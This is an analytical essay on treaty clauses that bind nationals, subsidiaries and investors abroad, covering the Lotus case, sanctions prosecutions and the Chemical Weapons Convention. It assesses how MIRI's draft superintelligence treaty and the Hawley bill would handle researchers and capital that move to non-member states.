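# Treaty clauses that bind nationals, subsidiaries and investors abroad, and their use in AI agreements

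## Why a treaty's rules stop at the border and how they can be extended

A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so work that its members forbid can move to a state that stayed out. Negotiators of arms control and sanctions agreements have tried to prevent this with anti-circumvention clauses, which are meant to keep members' people, firms and money out of forbidden work in non-member states. Such a clause may require each member to punish its citizens for what they do abroad, restrain foreign companies that its own firms control, or keep its investors out of certain foreign projects. Any agreement to limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building them, would also face the problem of work moving to non-member states.

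Suppose a government has joined an agreement of that kind and forbids a laboratory in its territory to begin a training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model. The laboratory complies. Over the following months, sixty of its researchers take jobs in a country that never joined. The laboratory's existing subsidiary there rents the processors, and the funds that had planned to finance the run at home invest in the subsidiary instead. The run goes ahead with much the same people and capital, but outside the territory where the ban applies.

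### The non-member state owes nothing

The host government in this case has broken no treaty. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which governs how treaties work, a treaty creates no duties or rights for a state that has not joined it unless that state consents. Article 35 requires that state to accept a duty expressly and in writing, whereas Article 36 presumes its assent to a right that the parties meant it to have. The host may therefore license the data centre, issue the visas and refuse every request for help from the treaty's members.

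Under Article 38, a treaty's rule can still bind states outside the treaty once it has become custom, a practice that states generally follow because they take it to be law. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, or OPCW (2014), which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, considers the ban on using these weapons to be custom. That ban builds on declarations and treaties going back to 1899, a history that a cap on training runs would lack.

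Article 34 does not affect the ties between a member state and its own people. Many of the researchers are still its citizens, the laboratory is still a company under its law, and the investors still bank there. A clause requiring the member to regulate them places the duty on a state that has consented, and the non-member acquires no obligation. Whether international law lets a state regulate conduct on foreign soil is a separate question, and the leading judgment on it concerns a collision at sea.

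### Making law and enforcing it

Lawyers split a state's authority into separate powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make a law apply to a person or an act. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to arrest, search, seize or punish. A 2006 survey by the United Nations secretariat for the International Law Commission, a body of jurists that works on codifying international law, also lists jurisdiction to adjudicate, the power of courts to decide a case. A state has no right to enforce a law it had no right to make, but it can have the right to make a law and still have no means of enforcing it where the offender lives.

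The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, drew this distinction in 1927. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* had struck and sunk the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a criminal court convicted him of manslaughter. France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law entitling it to try a Frenchman for what he had done aboard a French ship. Turkey replied that it could try him as long as no rule forbade it.

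The court accepted Turkey's framing of the question. It held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless custom or a treaty allows it. On its own territory, though, a state may apply its laws and open its courts to acts that took place abroad, and international law leaves it "a wide measure of discretion" limited only by specific prohibitions. France could not show that any prohibition covered the case. Turkey was able to imprison Demons because his ship had put in at a Turkish port. The court added that it would have been unlawful for a Turkish warship at the scene to send an officer aboard the *Lotus*, even to take evidence.

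Scholars still dispute how wide the discretion is. Gestri (1991), in *Jurisdiction over Private Extra-Territorial Activities under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes a minority who think international law limits only a state's coercive acts, not what its laws command. Most writers reject this view, and Gestri thinks state practice supports them, because governments protest against each other's more extravagant claims of jurisdiction. Some also reject the starting point of the *Lotus* judgment and argue that every law that applies abroad needs a recognised basis.

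This dispute matters little for a clause about a member's own nationals. All sides accept the territorial principle, under which a state regulates what happens on its soil. They contest the nationality principle least among the grounds for regulating conduct abroad. It lets a state regulate its own nationals wherever they are. When the Permanent Court described the restrictive theory of jurisdiction, it listed authority over nationals abroad as one of the theory's exceptions. The UN secretariat calls the nationality principle well established and applies it to companies, ships and aircraft as well as people.

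Common-law countries have tended to prosecute their citizens for conduct abroad only when the crime is very serious, such as treason or murder, though the secretariat says they have never protested when other countries went further. A treaty member might also want to apply its law to foreigners who build a dangerous model in a non-member state. The protective principle covers foreign threats to a state's fundamental interests, and the effects doctrine covers foreign conduct with substantial effects at home, but the secretariat reports that both are more controversial than jurisdiction over citizens.

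International law allows a member to regulate its nationals' conduct abroad but, without a treaty, seldom requires it to. An anti-circumvention clause does require it, and the other members can hold the member to that duty.

### A lawful ban without an arrest

In August 1992 the US Treasury learned that Bobby Fischer, the former world chess champion, planned to play Boris Spassky for a cash prize in Yugoslavia, which was then under sanctions. In an order of 21 August, reproduced in ChessBase's *Will Fischer be extradited?*, the Treasury told him that as a US citizen he was subject to the presidential order imposing them. Its theory, according to the Sun Journal (2004), was that the match would count as an export of services. The presidential order covered Fischer even though he would be playing in Yugoslavia, where chess was legal. The sanctions applied to "United States persons", which included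 permanent residents as well as citizens, as Opinio Juris noted in *Bobby Fischer, “United States Person”* (2008).

Fischer played anyway. He was then indicted and faced up to ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine, but American officers had no right to arrest him abroad. Twelve years later, at American urging, Japanese immigration officials detained him for travelling on a revoked passport. Iceland granted him citizenship, and Japan let him go there despite US requests to hand him over, as JURIST reported in *Japan says Fischer can go to Iceland* (2005). He lived in Iceland until his death in Reykjavik in January 2008, according to his obituary in the Los Angeles Times. No American court ever tried him, but because of the ban he could not go home without facing arrest, and he spent about eight months in Japanese detention.

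Virgil Griffith, another US citizen, got a different result under the same statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. In 2019 he told a conference in Pyongyang how cryptocurrency could help North Korea evade sanctions. US rules barred "a US person, wherever located" from exporting technology to the country, and prosecutors said Griffith had acknowledged that his talk amounted to a transfer of technical knowledge, the South China Morning Post reported. He pleaded guilty, and a court sentenced him to 63 months in prison and a $100,000 fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *U.S. Citizen Who Conspired to Assist North Korea in Evading Sanctions Sentenced*. Unlike Fischer, Griffith was in US custody. His case is also the closer model for AI work because he exported only expertise.

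A state that cannot arrest a citizen abroad may still be able to seize his property at home. Harry Blackmer, an American who had moved to Paris in 1924, ignored two subpoenas to testify at a criminal trial in Washington. In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a fine of $30,000 for each refusal, payable out of property that the trial court had seized in the United States. The Court held that a citizen living abroad remains bound by the laws that Congress applies to him there, and that an American consul who hands him a subpoena in France infringes no French right. It also held that Blackmer did not have to be present when he was found in contempt, since he had received notice and a chance to appear. The method worked because he had left assets in the United States. A young researcher who emigrates with few assets offers less to seize than a laboratory or a pension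 fund does.

### People, companies and money

Each of the three channels in the opening case gives the member a different legal handle.

The nationality principle covers researchers who are citizens but not their foreign colleagues, and a laboratory that hires internationally has many. The member state's territorial law binds those colleagues while they live there. After they leave, the statute binds them only if it also names permanent residents, as the Yugoslavia sanctions did. People can also change nationality, as Fischer did. They remain liable for earlier offences, but if they give up citizenship before joining a foreign project, a clause that covers only nationals does not apply to their work on it.

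A company's foreign branch is legally part of the company, so the home state's law can apply to it abroad. A subsidiary incorporated under the host state's law normally has the host's nationality, even if the parent owns every share. While states were still negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, Gestri saw a danger in its 1991 draft, which covered individuals abroad but not companies. He pointed to reports that Western nationals controlled firms in developing countries, particularly India, that had sold large quantities of chemical weapons material to Iraq and other Middle Eastern states. A member state can still regulate the parent, for instance by forbidding it to finance or staff the subsidiary.

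Money is in one respect the easiest of the three to regulate. An investor usually decides, signs and pays at home, so the home state can rely on the territorial principle and does not need to regulate the foreign recipient. Sweden restricted investment in South Africa in this way in 1979, and went further by extending the prohibition to Swedish companies' foreign-incorporated subsidiaries. Regulation is harder when the money passes through a fund or lender in a third country, because the investor can truthfully say that it never dealt with the barred project.

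Whichever channel a clause addresses, it has an effect only if a whole chain holds:

1. *Treaty duty.* The agreement has to oblige members to act against conduct abroad; a bare permission adds nothing to what they can already do.
2. *National statute.* Prosecutors generally need a domestic offence to charge. By April 2014, almost seventeen years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, 136 of its parties had told the OPCW that they had made the forbidden activities crimes, and 121 that they had extended those laws to their nationals abroad, as the convention requires.
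3. *Detection.* Fischer played in public. A researcher who changes employers and stops publishing gives the authorities much less to notice.
4. *Proof.* Contracts, logs and witnesses may all be in the non-member state, where a member's investigators cannot work without consent.
5. *Custody or assets.* The offender must come within reach, or own something that is. Extradition is a weak substitute, since it commonly requires dual criminality, meaning that the act is a crime in both states, and a government that stayed out of an AI agreement has probably not outlawed frontier AI work.
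6. *Penalty.* It has to outweigh what the foreign project offers, including any promise to pay the fine.

Fischer's case failed only at the custody stage. The opening case could fail at almost any stage, and in different ways for each channel. The laboratory and its investors are easy to find and have assets at home, but the researchers may have neither an address nor property there.

### Four ways to write the clause

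The wording of a clause's scope determines how much of this the treaty is meant to cover. Three of the wordings below are based on the negotiations on chemical weapons. The fourth comes from resolution 1718, in which the UN Security Council (2006) ordered states to stop help for North Korea's weapons programmes.

| Wording | What it covers | What it misses in the opening case |
|---|---|---|
| "on its territory" | Acts by anyone inside the border, companies included | The researchers after they leave; the subsidiary |
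| "under its jurisdiction or control" | Territory, ships and aircraft under its flag, and places it holds in fact, such as occupied land or bases abroad | The same, if the words describe places and not persons |
| "its nationals anywhere" | Citizens in any country, member or not; companies only if "nationals" includes them | Foreign staff who have left; the subsidiary |
| "by their nationals or from their territories" | Acts by nationals anywhere, and acts by anyone that start on the territory | Foreign staff who have left; the subsidiary, when it draws on nothing from the member |

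The phrase "jurisdiction or control" may cover less than it seems to. In the 1991 chemical weapons draft, both words referred to places. The draft didn't define "control", which Gestri read as covering military occupation and foreign bases. If an AI agreement referred to *persons* under a member's jurisdiction, a court could read it to include citizens abroad, but a government that disliked the burden could just as easily read it to exclude them. Drafters who want to cover nationals abroad would do better to name them explicitly.

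The Security Council's wording suits work that people can do remotely. Because it applies to a member state's territory as well as its nationals, it covers a foreign engineer who advises the outside project by video call from that state, and a citizen who has moved abroad. Resolution 1718 applied it to "technical training, advice, services or assistance", so it covered know-how as well as hardware. The Council also barred such transfers from North Korea or by its nationals. A matching AI clause would stop members from buying expertise that an outside project had developed.

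The Council addressed the resolution to every member of the United Nations. Those states had accepted the Council's binding decisions when they joined, so Article 34 left hardly any government outside the resolution. Drafting alone cannot achieve that reach. But any of the Council's five permanent members can veto such a resolution. If the outside laboratory operates in one of them, the others have only their own statutes to rely on.

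## What draft AI treaties say about helping projects in non-member states

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far smarter than people until it is safe, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The full draft treaty has fifteen articles and is meant for a coalition led by the United States and China. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. To keep developers well short of that, the agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval for runs above 10²², and restrict research into more efficient or more powerful methods.

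The authors expect the United States and China to bring nearly every other state into the agreement, but they still see non-member states as one way it could fail. Several articles deal with these states, and most of those articles concern chips or governments. The draft is much less clear about a member state's citizen who moves to a non-member state and continues forbidden work there.

### What members must do about outsiders

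Under the general promise in Article I, each member prohibits and prevents the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions". Each also "assists, or does not impede, reasonable measures" that other members take to stop anyone in a non-member state from building it.

The word "or" lets a member meet the second duty by not obstructing other members that act. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement confirms that Article I does not oblige signatories to enforce the ban on non-signatories. In the case of the laboratory whose sixty researchers left for a country outside the treaty, the home government need not call anyone back or complain to the host under this sentence. But it could not obstruct another member that put reasonable sanctions on the laboratory's foreign subsidiary.

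Scher and colleagues consider this stronger than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which nuclear-armed members promise not to "assist, encourage, or induce" other states to acquire nuclear weapons. They argue that the world could not risk even one superintelligence, so declining to help is not enough. But under their addition, a member has to do little until another member acts first. Article X is weaker still. It encourages members to help detect dangerous work in non-member countries but expressly does not oblige them to.

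The firmest rule about outsiders is Article VI's presumption of denial for any sale or transfer of AI chips to non-member states or to "entities outside a Party State". The laboratory would therefore struggle to ship processors to its own subsidiary, though the subsidiary could still rent any that were already in the host country. By the paper's figures, sixteen Nvidia H100s, its reference chip, would need two years to reach the forbidden 10²⁴ operations. A thousand of them, worth roughly $30 million at 2025 prices, would need about twelve days. If the host already has a data centre of that size, export controls on new chips come too late to stop the run, and rules about people and money matter more.

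### Eight kinds of forbidden help

Most of those rules are in Article VIII, which lets the coalition's technical body classify sensitive research as "controlled", meaning it may continue under monitoring, or "prohibited". Restricted topics include training methods that sharply raise a general-purpose model's abilities or cut the computing power it needs, techniques for spreading a training run across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. Work on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, stays unrestricted as long as it does not advance general abilities toward superintelligence.

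Paragraph 3 bars each member from conducting prohibited research and requires it to prevent such research "by any entity within its jurisdiction". Under paragraph 4, members must not "assist, encourage, or share" prohibited research, and the text lists eight ways of doing so: funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, providing controlled tools or chips, and facilitating collaboration.

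That covers most of what an outside project would want from a member's people and companies, and the paragraph has no geographical limit. But its grammatical subject is "Parties to the Agreement", which means states. Paragraph 3 covers private actors, but only their research, not the help they give. Neither paragraph covers a pension fund that pays for prohibited research in a non-member state, because the fund is not a state and conducts no research.

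The commentary shows that paragraph 4 is meant to cover private conduct. It explains the long list with the example of a company in one jurisdiction that hires an employee in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third. Each state is meant to be responsible for "prohibiting and preventing the individual activities" that make up the whole. But the commentary is not part of the treaty text, and negotiators who preferred the narrower version could leave it out.

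The example works well when all three states are members, because each has one part of the project to stop. If the state with the chips is not a member, the company's government must still stop the hiring and the payments, and the employee's government must still stop the remote work, so the project loses both. If the employee then moves to the state with the chips, the employee's government no longer has anyone on its territory to stop, and whether it owes the other members anything depends on what "within its jurisdiction" means. If the company also leaves the hiring to a subsidiary in the host state that raises its own money there, the company's government is left with a parent that only owns shares, and ownership is not one of the eight forms of help.

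### Penalties and monitoring under Article IX

Article IX requires each member to create or empower an agency that will "impose penalties to deter domestic researchers and organizations" from restricted research, and to pass any laws this needs. It sets no amounts, but penalties must be proportionate to the violation and heavy enough to deter. Scher and colleagues cite as precedent the fines and prison terms in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 for disclosing nuclear secrets, and note that states punish treason even more severely.

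A footnote suggests that members might explore extending crimes against humanity, as defined in the statute of the International Criminal Court, to cover researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. The court can try nationals of the court's member states wherever they commit the crime, so the extension would apply to researchers abroad in a way that Article IX does not. Neither the United States nor China is a member of the court.

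The article also lists ways to verify the research ban. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on restricted topics, while the researcher's "home state" watches for misconduct. The technical body could monitor those people's employment and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. The article introduces these measures with "could include", so none of them is fixed. It considers verification feasible because the group is small. It estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and notes a common belief that only some hundreds are critical to frontier work.

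Employment monitoring would probably reveal that a well-known researcher had left a job in California or Beijing, but it might not reveal where the researcher went. A variant of the treaty, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would cover this too. Its Article IX provides for monitoring researchers' "employment status and whereabouts". However, monitoring researchers' whereabouts does not make their work abroad an offence, and the variant also directs its penalties at "domestic" researchers.

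Scher and colleagues rely on norms as well as prosecution. They expect that most researchers want to be law-abiding and employed, so putting the work outside accepted norms would deter many of them. That is plausible for the thousands who stay, but the few who emigrate to continue the work are the least likely to be deterred.

Article X requires members to protect people who report dangerous projects in good faith, and to offer them asylum or humanitarian protection. It covers any activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction, not just treaty violations, so it would protect an engineer who worked on a project in a non-member state and then exposed it. It bars criminal action in retaliation for the report, but it is less clear that it would excuse the engineer's earlier work on the project.

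### Do the duties "travel with people"?

A week after releasing its draft, the MIRI Technical Governance Team answered the obvious objection in a post of 25 November 2025, *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?* ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) The team considers emigration a serious danger because few people can advance frontier AI, and even a handful of them could give an outside programme disproportionate capability.

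A post by the MIRI Technical Governance Team says the draft treaty's obligations not to assist "travel with people and organizations". It says paragraph 4 of Article VIII would make it unlawful for "Parties and their persons" to fund, host, teach or otherwise enable banned research anywhere. The post adds that researchers need to know they risk arrest even if they move to a non-member state.

That paragraph contains neither "their persons" nor "anywhere". The post's term "Banned Research" comes from the online version of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where the sentence in Article VIII also begins "No Party shall". Whether the post is right therefore depends on how broadly the existing words can be read.

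The clauses apply most broadly to help given from within a member's territory. A fund that wires money from New York, a professor in Shanghai who teaches an outside team by video, and a parent company that supervises a foreign laboratory from its head office in a member state all act on a member's territory. If paragraph 4 covers private conduct, as it is meant to according to the commentary, the member must stop them wherever the research takes place. Much of the post's claim therefore holds for organisations and investors.

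The emigrant's case is harder, because "jurisdiction" can mean either legal authority, which extends to nationals abroad, or a set of places. If it means legal authority, paragraph 3 obliges a member to stop its emigrants' research. Article I gives this reading some support, since "borders and jurisdictions" would be repetitive if both words meant territory. But "jurisdictions" could just as easily refer to ships or overseas bases there, and elsewhere the draft uses "jurisdiction" for places. Article V has members consolidate the chip clusters "within their jurisdiction", Article I mentions development "within non-Party states and jurisdictions", and the company, employee and chips in the commentary are each in a different jurisdiction. The draft's twenty definitions include neither "jurisdiction" nor "entity". A government that did not want to pursue its emigrants would have the stronger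 argument.

Article I could also be read to cover work abroad. It says that a member does not "engage in or permit" activities that materially advance toward superintelligence, and this phrase has no territorial limit. A state that could lawfully forbid its citizen's work abroad but chooses not to arguably permits it. This reading would cover individuals, companies and investors. However, the sentence covers activities "as described in this Agreement", which refers back to the articles that contain the words "within its jurisdiction".

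Even on a generous reading of Articles I and VIII, the duty to punish in Article IX covers "domestic" researchers, a term that does not obviously include a citizen who has lived in a non-member state for three years. None of the treaty's fifteen articles mentions extradition. Members could threaten such a citizen with arrest only under national laws they chose to pass, like the US sanctions rules under which Virgil Griffith was arrested after his talk in Pyongyang. The treaty allows members to pass such laws, but the others could hardly accuse a member of a breach if it declined.

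They would also lack a way to act on the accusation if the member were one of the two founders. The draft's Executive Council decides whether a member has violated the agreement, and can then demand extra monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. It starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only by consensus, so either could block a finding that it had let its own researchers leave.

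A few wording changes would fix most of this. The draft borrows heavily from the Chemical Weapons Convention and cites that treaty's Article VII as a precedent for controlling dangerous ingredients, but it leaves out the same article's duty to extend criminal law to nationals abroad. Adding "and by its nationals anywhere" to paragraph 3 would cover citizens who emigrate. Covering those who only fund or teach would also require a reference to assistance, and the draft's Article IX would have to drop the word "domestic".

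Members would also need to warn researchers abroad when the restrictions change. The technical body's director-general can change the boundaries of restricted research immediately, for up to thirty days, when delay would be a security risk. Article IX requires national agencies to explain the categories to domestic researchers, but nobody has to tell those abroad, so an engineer in a non-member state could suddenly be breaking the rules without knowing it.

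A similar problem arises when a member withdraws. Article XV gives the withdrawing state twelve months to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, but it does not restrict researchers. Citizens of other members who already work there would then be working in a non-member state.

### Sanctions, sabotage and trade barriers

The draft compensates for its weak rules on people by giving members strong powers against projects. If there is credible evidence that any state "or other actor" is trying to build superintelligence, Article XII allows members to take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. Except in emergencies, members must first try other measures, such as trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

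Asset restrictions could partly substitute for a nationality clause. A member could freeze an emigrant researcher's house or savings at home, much as an American court seized Harry Blackmer's property while he lived in Paris. A visa ban would not affect the member's own citizens. All these measures are optional, so a member may choose not to use them against its emigrants.

Article XII applies to non-members that act "in violation of" the treaty's articles, even though non-members never accepted them. Members promise not to treat actions taken under Article XII as aggression, but that promise does not bind the target. Scher and colleagues rely instead on the right of self-defence under the UN Charter, which they argue may justify acting before a superintelligence exists. This is a much more contested legal basis for stopping a laboratory than a member's authority over its own citizens.

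A proposal that eva b posted on the forum LessWrong calls for a coalition of middle powers that would try to prevent superintelligence even if the superpowers refused to join. To push non-members into a verification system, the coalition would impose comprehensive export controls on AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. The proposal suggests using Articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft for the verification system. A coalition that adopted those articles would face the same uncertainty about emigrants, and the problem would be more serious because non-members would include the countries with the leading laboratories.

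### The Hawley bill

The closest thing to a clause on nationals is in an American bill with a different purpose. On 29 January 2025, shortly after the Chinese model DeepSeek alarmed American investors, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. According to his office's announcement, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, the bill would ban trade in AI technology with China. It would also bar American companies from doing AI research in China or with Chinese companies, and from investing in Chinese AI development.

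According to AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, the prohibitions apply to "U.S. persons", a term that in American controls usually means citizens, permanent residents, companies incorporated in the country and anyone present there. A bill that uses the term this way would still apply to an American engineer who moved to Beijing. PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, describes a ban on knowingly conducting AI research "for, in, or with" Chinese entities of concern, on passing them research information, and on owning or financing them. The ban expressly covers work by a person who has already moved abroad and the mere holding of shares, both of which MIRI's draft leaves open.

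The Secretary of Commerce would enforce the penalties. The import penalty drew attention. *Hawley's AI bill proposes jail for downloading Chinese AI models* reported that anyone who knowingly downloaded a model such as DeepSeek could face up to 20 years in prison, a $1 million fine or both.

The bill is so broad partly because it applies regardless of what the research is. It would treat a translation tool and a record-breaking training run alike if the partner were a Chinese entity of concern. *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) called it a sweeping attempt to cut ties that risked stifling innovation and damaging American technical dominance. A treaty clause could use the bill's list of people and acts, but it would need MIRI's narrower definition of the forbidden work. It would also need a different target, because the bill targets China, one of the two states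 that MIRI wants to lead the coalition.

Congress has not acted on the bill since the day it was introduced. WTFVote, another tracker, lists the latest action as referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 29 January 2025. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

The table compares the bill with the main provisions of MIRI's draft.

| Provision | Who is bound | Acts | Where | Penalty |
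|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, Article I | Member states | Developing or permitting superintelligence; impeding other members' reasonable measures | Own "borders and jurisdictions"; the second duty concerns non-member states | Council measures against the state, such as sanctions or loss of hardware |
| Article VI(4) | Member states | Selling or transferring AI chips without authorisation | To non-member states and entities outside members | As for Article I |
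| Article VIII(3) | Member states, which must stop entities | Prohibited research | "Within its jurisdiction"; emigrants doubtful | National penalties under Article IX |
| Article VIII(4) | Member states; private helpers if the commentary is followed | Eight kinds of help, including funding, teaching and supervising | No stated limit; clearest when the help starts in a member state | None specified for private helpers |
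| Article IX(1) | Member states, which must punish "domestic" researchers and organisations | Restricted research | Probably at home only | No amounts; proportionate and heavy enough to deter |
| Article XII | Nobody is obliged to act; members may target any state or actor | Trying to build or deploy superintelligence | Anywhere | Sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans, then sabotage or force |
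| Hawley bill (not enacted) | US persons | AI research with Chinese entities of concern; transfers; ownership and financing | In China, or with those entities | Enforcement by the Commerce Secretary; reportedly up to 20 years in prison for knowing downloads |

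## The chemical weapons duty to punish nationals wherever they act

The Chemical Weapons Convention contains the duty that MIRI's draft leaves out. Since the convention took effect in 1997, its Article VII has required every member to apply its criminal law to its citizens' chemical weapons work anywhere in the world, including in countries that never joined. The convention now has 193 members, and the OPCW, which administers it, counts each year how many have passed the required laws. About two-thirds report that their laws fully cover citizens abroad.

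### What Article VII(1) requires

Article VII(1)(a) of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to prohibit people and companies on its territory, or in any other place under its jurisdiction, from doing anything the convention forbids a member state to do, and to make it a crime. Article VII(1)(b) requires a member to "not permit" such activity in any place under its control, such as a base abroad. Sims (2003), in *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that "not permit" obliges a government to act, and that withholding official approval is not enough.

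Subparagraph (c) requires a member to extend the criminal law it passed under (a) to any prohibited activity "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality, in conformity with international law". "Natural persons" means human beings, not companies or other "legal persons".

Under (c), a citizen may not do what the convention forbids a member state to do, whatever the law of the country where he works. Suppose a French chemist takes a job at a nerve agent plant in a country outside the convention, where the plant is legal and the government breaks no treaty. France must still make the chemist's work a crime, because the convention forbids France to run such a plant itself. Article I also forbids members to assist, encourage or induce anyone to do prohibited work, so French law must also cover a consultant who only advises the plant.

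The words "in conformity with international law" preserve any limits that international law sets on a state's authority over its citizens abroad. Gestri noted that lawyers commonly accept such limits even though they accept the nationality principle.

Because (c) extends the law passed under (a) to nationals' acts abroad, it also extends any gaps in that law. Sims reported that 11 of the 86 members that answered an OPCW questionnaire had no legislation enforcing the convention's basic prohibitions, and so had none to extend.

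### Why companies are missing

The 1990 negotiating text had no clause on nationals abroad. According to Gestri, delegations generally agreed in consultations that a state could regulate people and companies on its territory. But they disagreed about how far they were able or willing to punish their nationals, individuals or companies, for acts elsewhere. The 1991 draft included the clause, but only for individuals.

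The background Gestri describes suggests one reason for the limit, though he does not single one out. Governments had long quarrelled over attempts to apply competition law, export controls and embargoes to businesses in other countries. States where those businesses were based had reason to avoid a treaty that endorsed the practice. Another obstacle was probably that subparagraph (c) extends criminal law, and some legal systems did not hold companies criminally liable.

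Gestri proposed that each member forbid all companies incorporated under its law from doing prohibited work anywhere. His clause would have covered a company's foreign branches but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries. He expected few objections. The International Court of Justice had linked a company's nationality to the state where it is incorporated and has its registered office, in its 1970 *Barcelona Traction* judgment on a state's right to bring claims on a company's behalf.

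The negotiators did not adopt it, but they did strengthen the duty at home. The 1991 draft mentioned criminal law only in (c), whereas the final text also requires criminal law in (a), where it applies to companies and foreigners too.

If a company's head office in a member state orders equipment for a foreign weapons plant, the company is acting on that state's territory and (a) applies. Managers who are citizens of that state commit a crime if they take part, wherever they are. The convention therefore misses only a company that makes its decisions outside the member's territory and staffs the work with foreigners. This would be an unusual way to run a chemical manufacturer, but an AI laboratory could do it quite easily, with a foreign branch that rents processors and hires locally.

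Members may go further than the convention requires. The United Kingdom's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 applies abroad to companies incorporated in the UK as well as to UK nationals.

### From treaty to statute

The OPCW secretariat's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010) offers members sample clauses as illustrations, not as model law. Under the clause on conduct abroad, if a national does something abroad that would have been an offence at home, the law treats him as having done it at home. The kit advises legislators to define "person" so that its offences cover companies, but this clause begins "Any natural person". A legislature that copies it therefore leaves out companies acting abroad, as the treaty does.

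The kit's clause on accomplices has a less obvious weakness. It punishes anyone who assists another person to commit an offence under the national law. Suppose the consultant at the nerve agent plant is French, while everyone who makes the agent is a citizen of the host state. French law does not apply to those workers, so the consultant could argue that he assisted no offence under it. A court might answer that the fiction treats everyone's acts at the plant, including the workers', as if they took place in France. The convention avoids this argument because Article I forbids helping anyone with a prohibited activity, whether or not that person commits a crime. An AI statute would do better to follow the convention, since the people running an outside project would often be foreigners.

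Another sample clause covers activity in non-member states involving Schedule 1 chemicals, the ones the convention controls most tightly. A licensed laboratory at home may make these chemicals for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, but producing, acquiring, keeping or using them in a non-member state is an offence whatever the purpose. A citizen who made one there for cancer research would be committing a crime, and the prosecutor would not have to prove any intent to make a weapon.

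Hong Kong has no nationality of its own, so its chemical weapons bill had to adapt the duty by combining Chinese nationality with a local test. According to a Legislative Council brief, clause 5 prohibits the use, development, production, possession and transfer of chemical weapons, as well as military preparation for their use. Clause 6 extends the prohibition to acts outside Hong Kong by Chinese nationals who are permanent residents of the territory. It would not cover an Indian engineer with permanent residence in Hong Kong who acted abroad, whereas the American sanctions on Yugoslavia covered permanent residents.

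A statute must also cover people who work for the government. British campaigners secured a section of the 1996 act that extends it to everyone in public service, including defence scientists and soldiers. Sims records that the campaigners had been encouraged by Australian and Canadian laws passed shortly before. An AI law that exempted military laboratories would leave out some of the people most able to help a foreign ally's project.

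### Help from other members

Article VII(2) requires members to cooperate and give "the appropriate form of legal assistance". It does not say what form is appropriate, so it creates no clear duty to extradite. It also does not bind a non-member state, even if the documents and witnesses are there.

Other members may still hold useful evidence. The kit's sample clause lets authorities exchange information about listed chemicals, related technology, and the people involved in production or trade. The receiving authority must promise to use the information only for the law's purposes, and can use it in a criminal trial only if it was obtained under the rules on judicial cooperation. In an AI case, a researcher's salary might pass through a bank in a second member state, and a former colleague might have moved to a third. A home state that could get both the bank records and the colleague's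 testimony might not need the host's help.

### How many members have passed the laws

The OPCW uses the term "initial measures" for the minimum that every member's laws need to cover. These measures include definitions, controls on listed chemicals, prohibitions, penalties and the extension of the law to nationals abroad. According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 130 of the 193 members, or 67%, had laws covering all of them on 31 July 2025. Another 36 covered some, and 27 had adopted no law or had not reported one. A year earlier, the figures were 128, 36 and 29.

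By July 2025, 132 members had fully extended their chemical weapons laws to nationals abroad and 9 had done so in part, compared with 131 and 7 a year earlier. The other 52 members have no reported power to punish a citizen for chemical weapons work abroad, though at least 25 of them have some chemical weapons legislation. The country tables in the OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2024) show that Bahrain, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Ecuador and Honduras had adopted every initial measure except the extension to nationals.

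The number of members whose laws cover nationals abroad rose only from 122 in 2013 to 132 twelve years later. National laws in general had changed much faster in the previous decade. Sims reported that just 42 members had legislation in all key areas in early 2003, and by 2013 the OPCW counted 107 with all initial measures. The comparison is rough because the OPCW changed its criteria in 2013, but most of the governments that were going to legislate seem to have done so within about fifteen years. Of the 27 members without a reported law, 25 have told the OPCW about a draft, and some say theirs has been stuck for years.

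These figures come from governments' own reports. When a member doesn't reply, the OPCW generally leaves that member's status unchanged. Only 9 of the 27 members without a reported law answered the 2025 request. None of the indicators counts investigations or trials.

For an AI agreement, which members have a law would matter more than how many do. By 2024, China, France, Germany, India and Canada had fully extended their chemical weapons laws to nationals abroad. Chad, Eritrea and Haiti had not, but very few frontier AI researchers are citizens of those countries. If the few countries where most of these researchers are citizens passed good laws, an AI clause could work reasonably well even if many other members did not.

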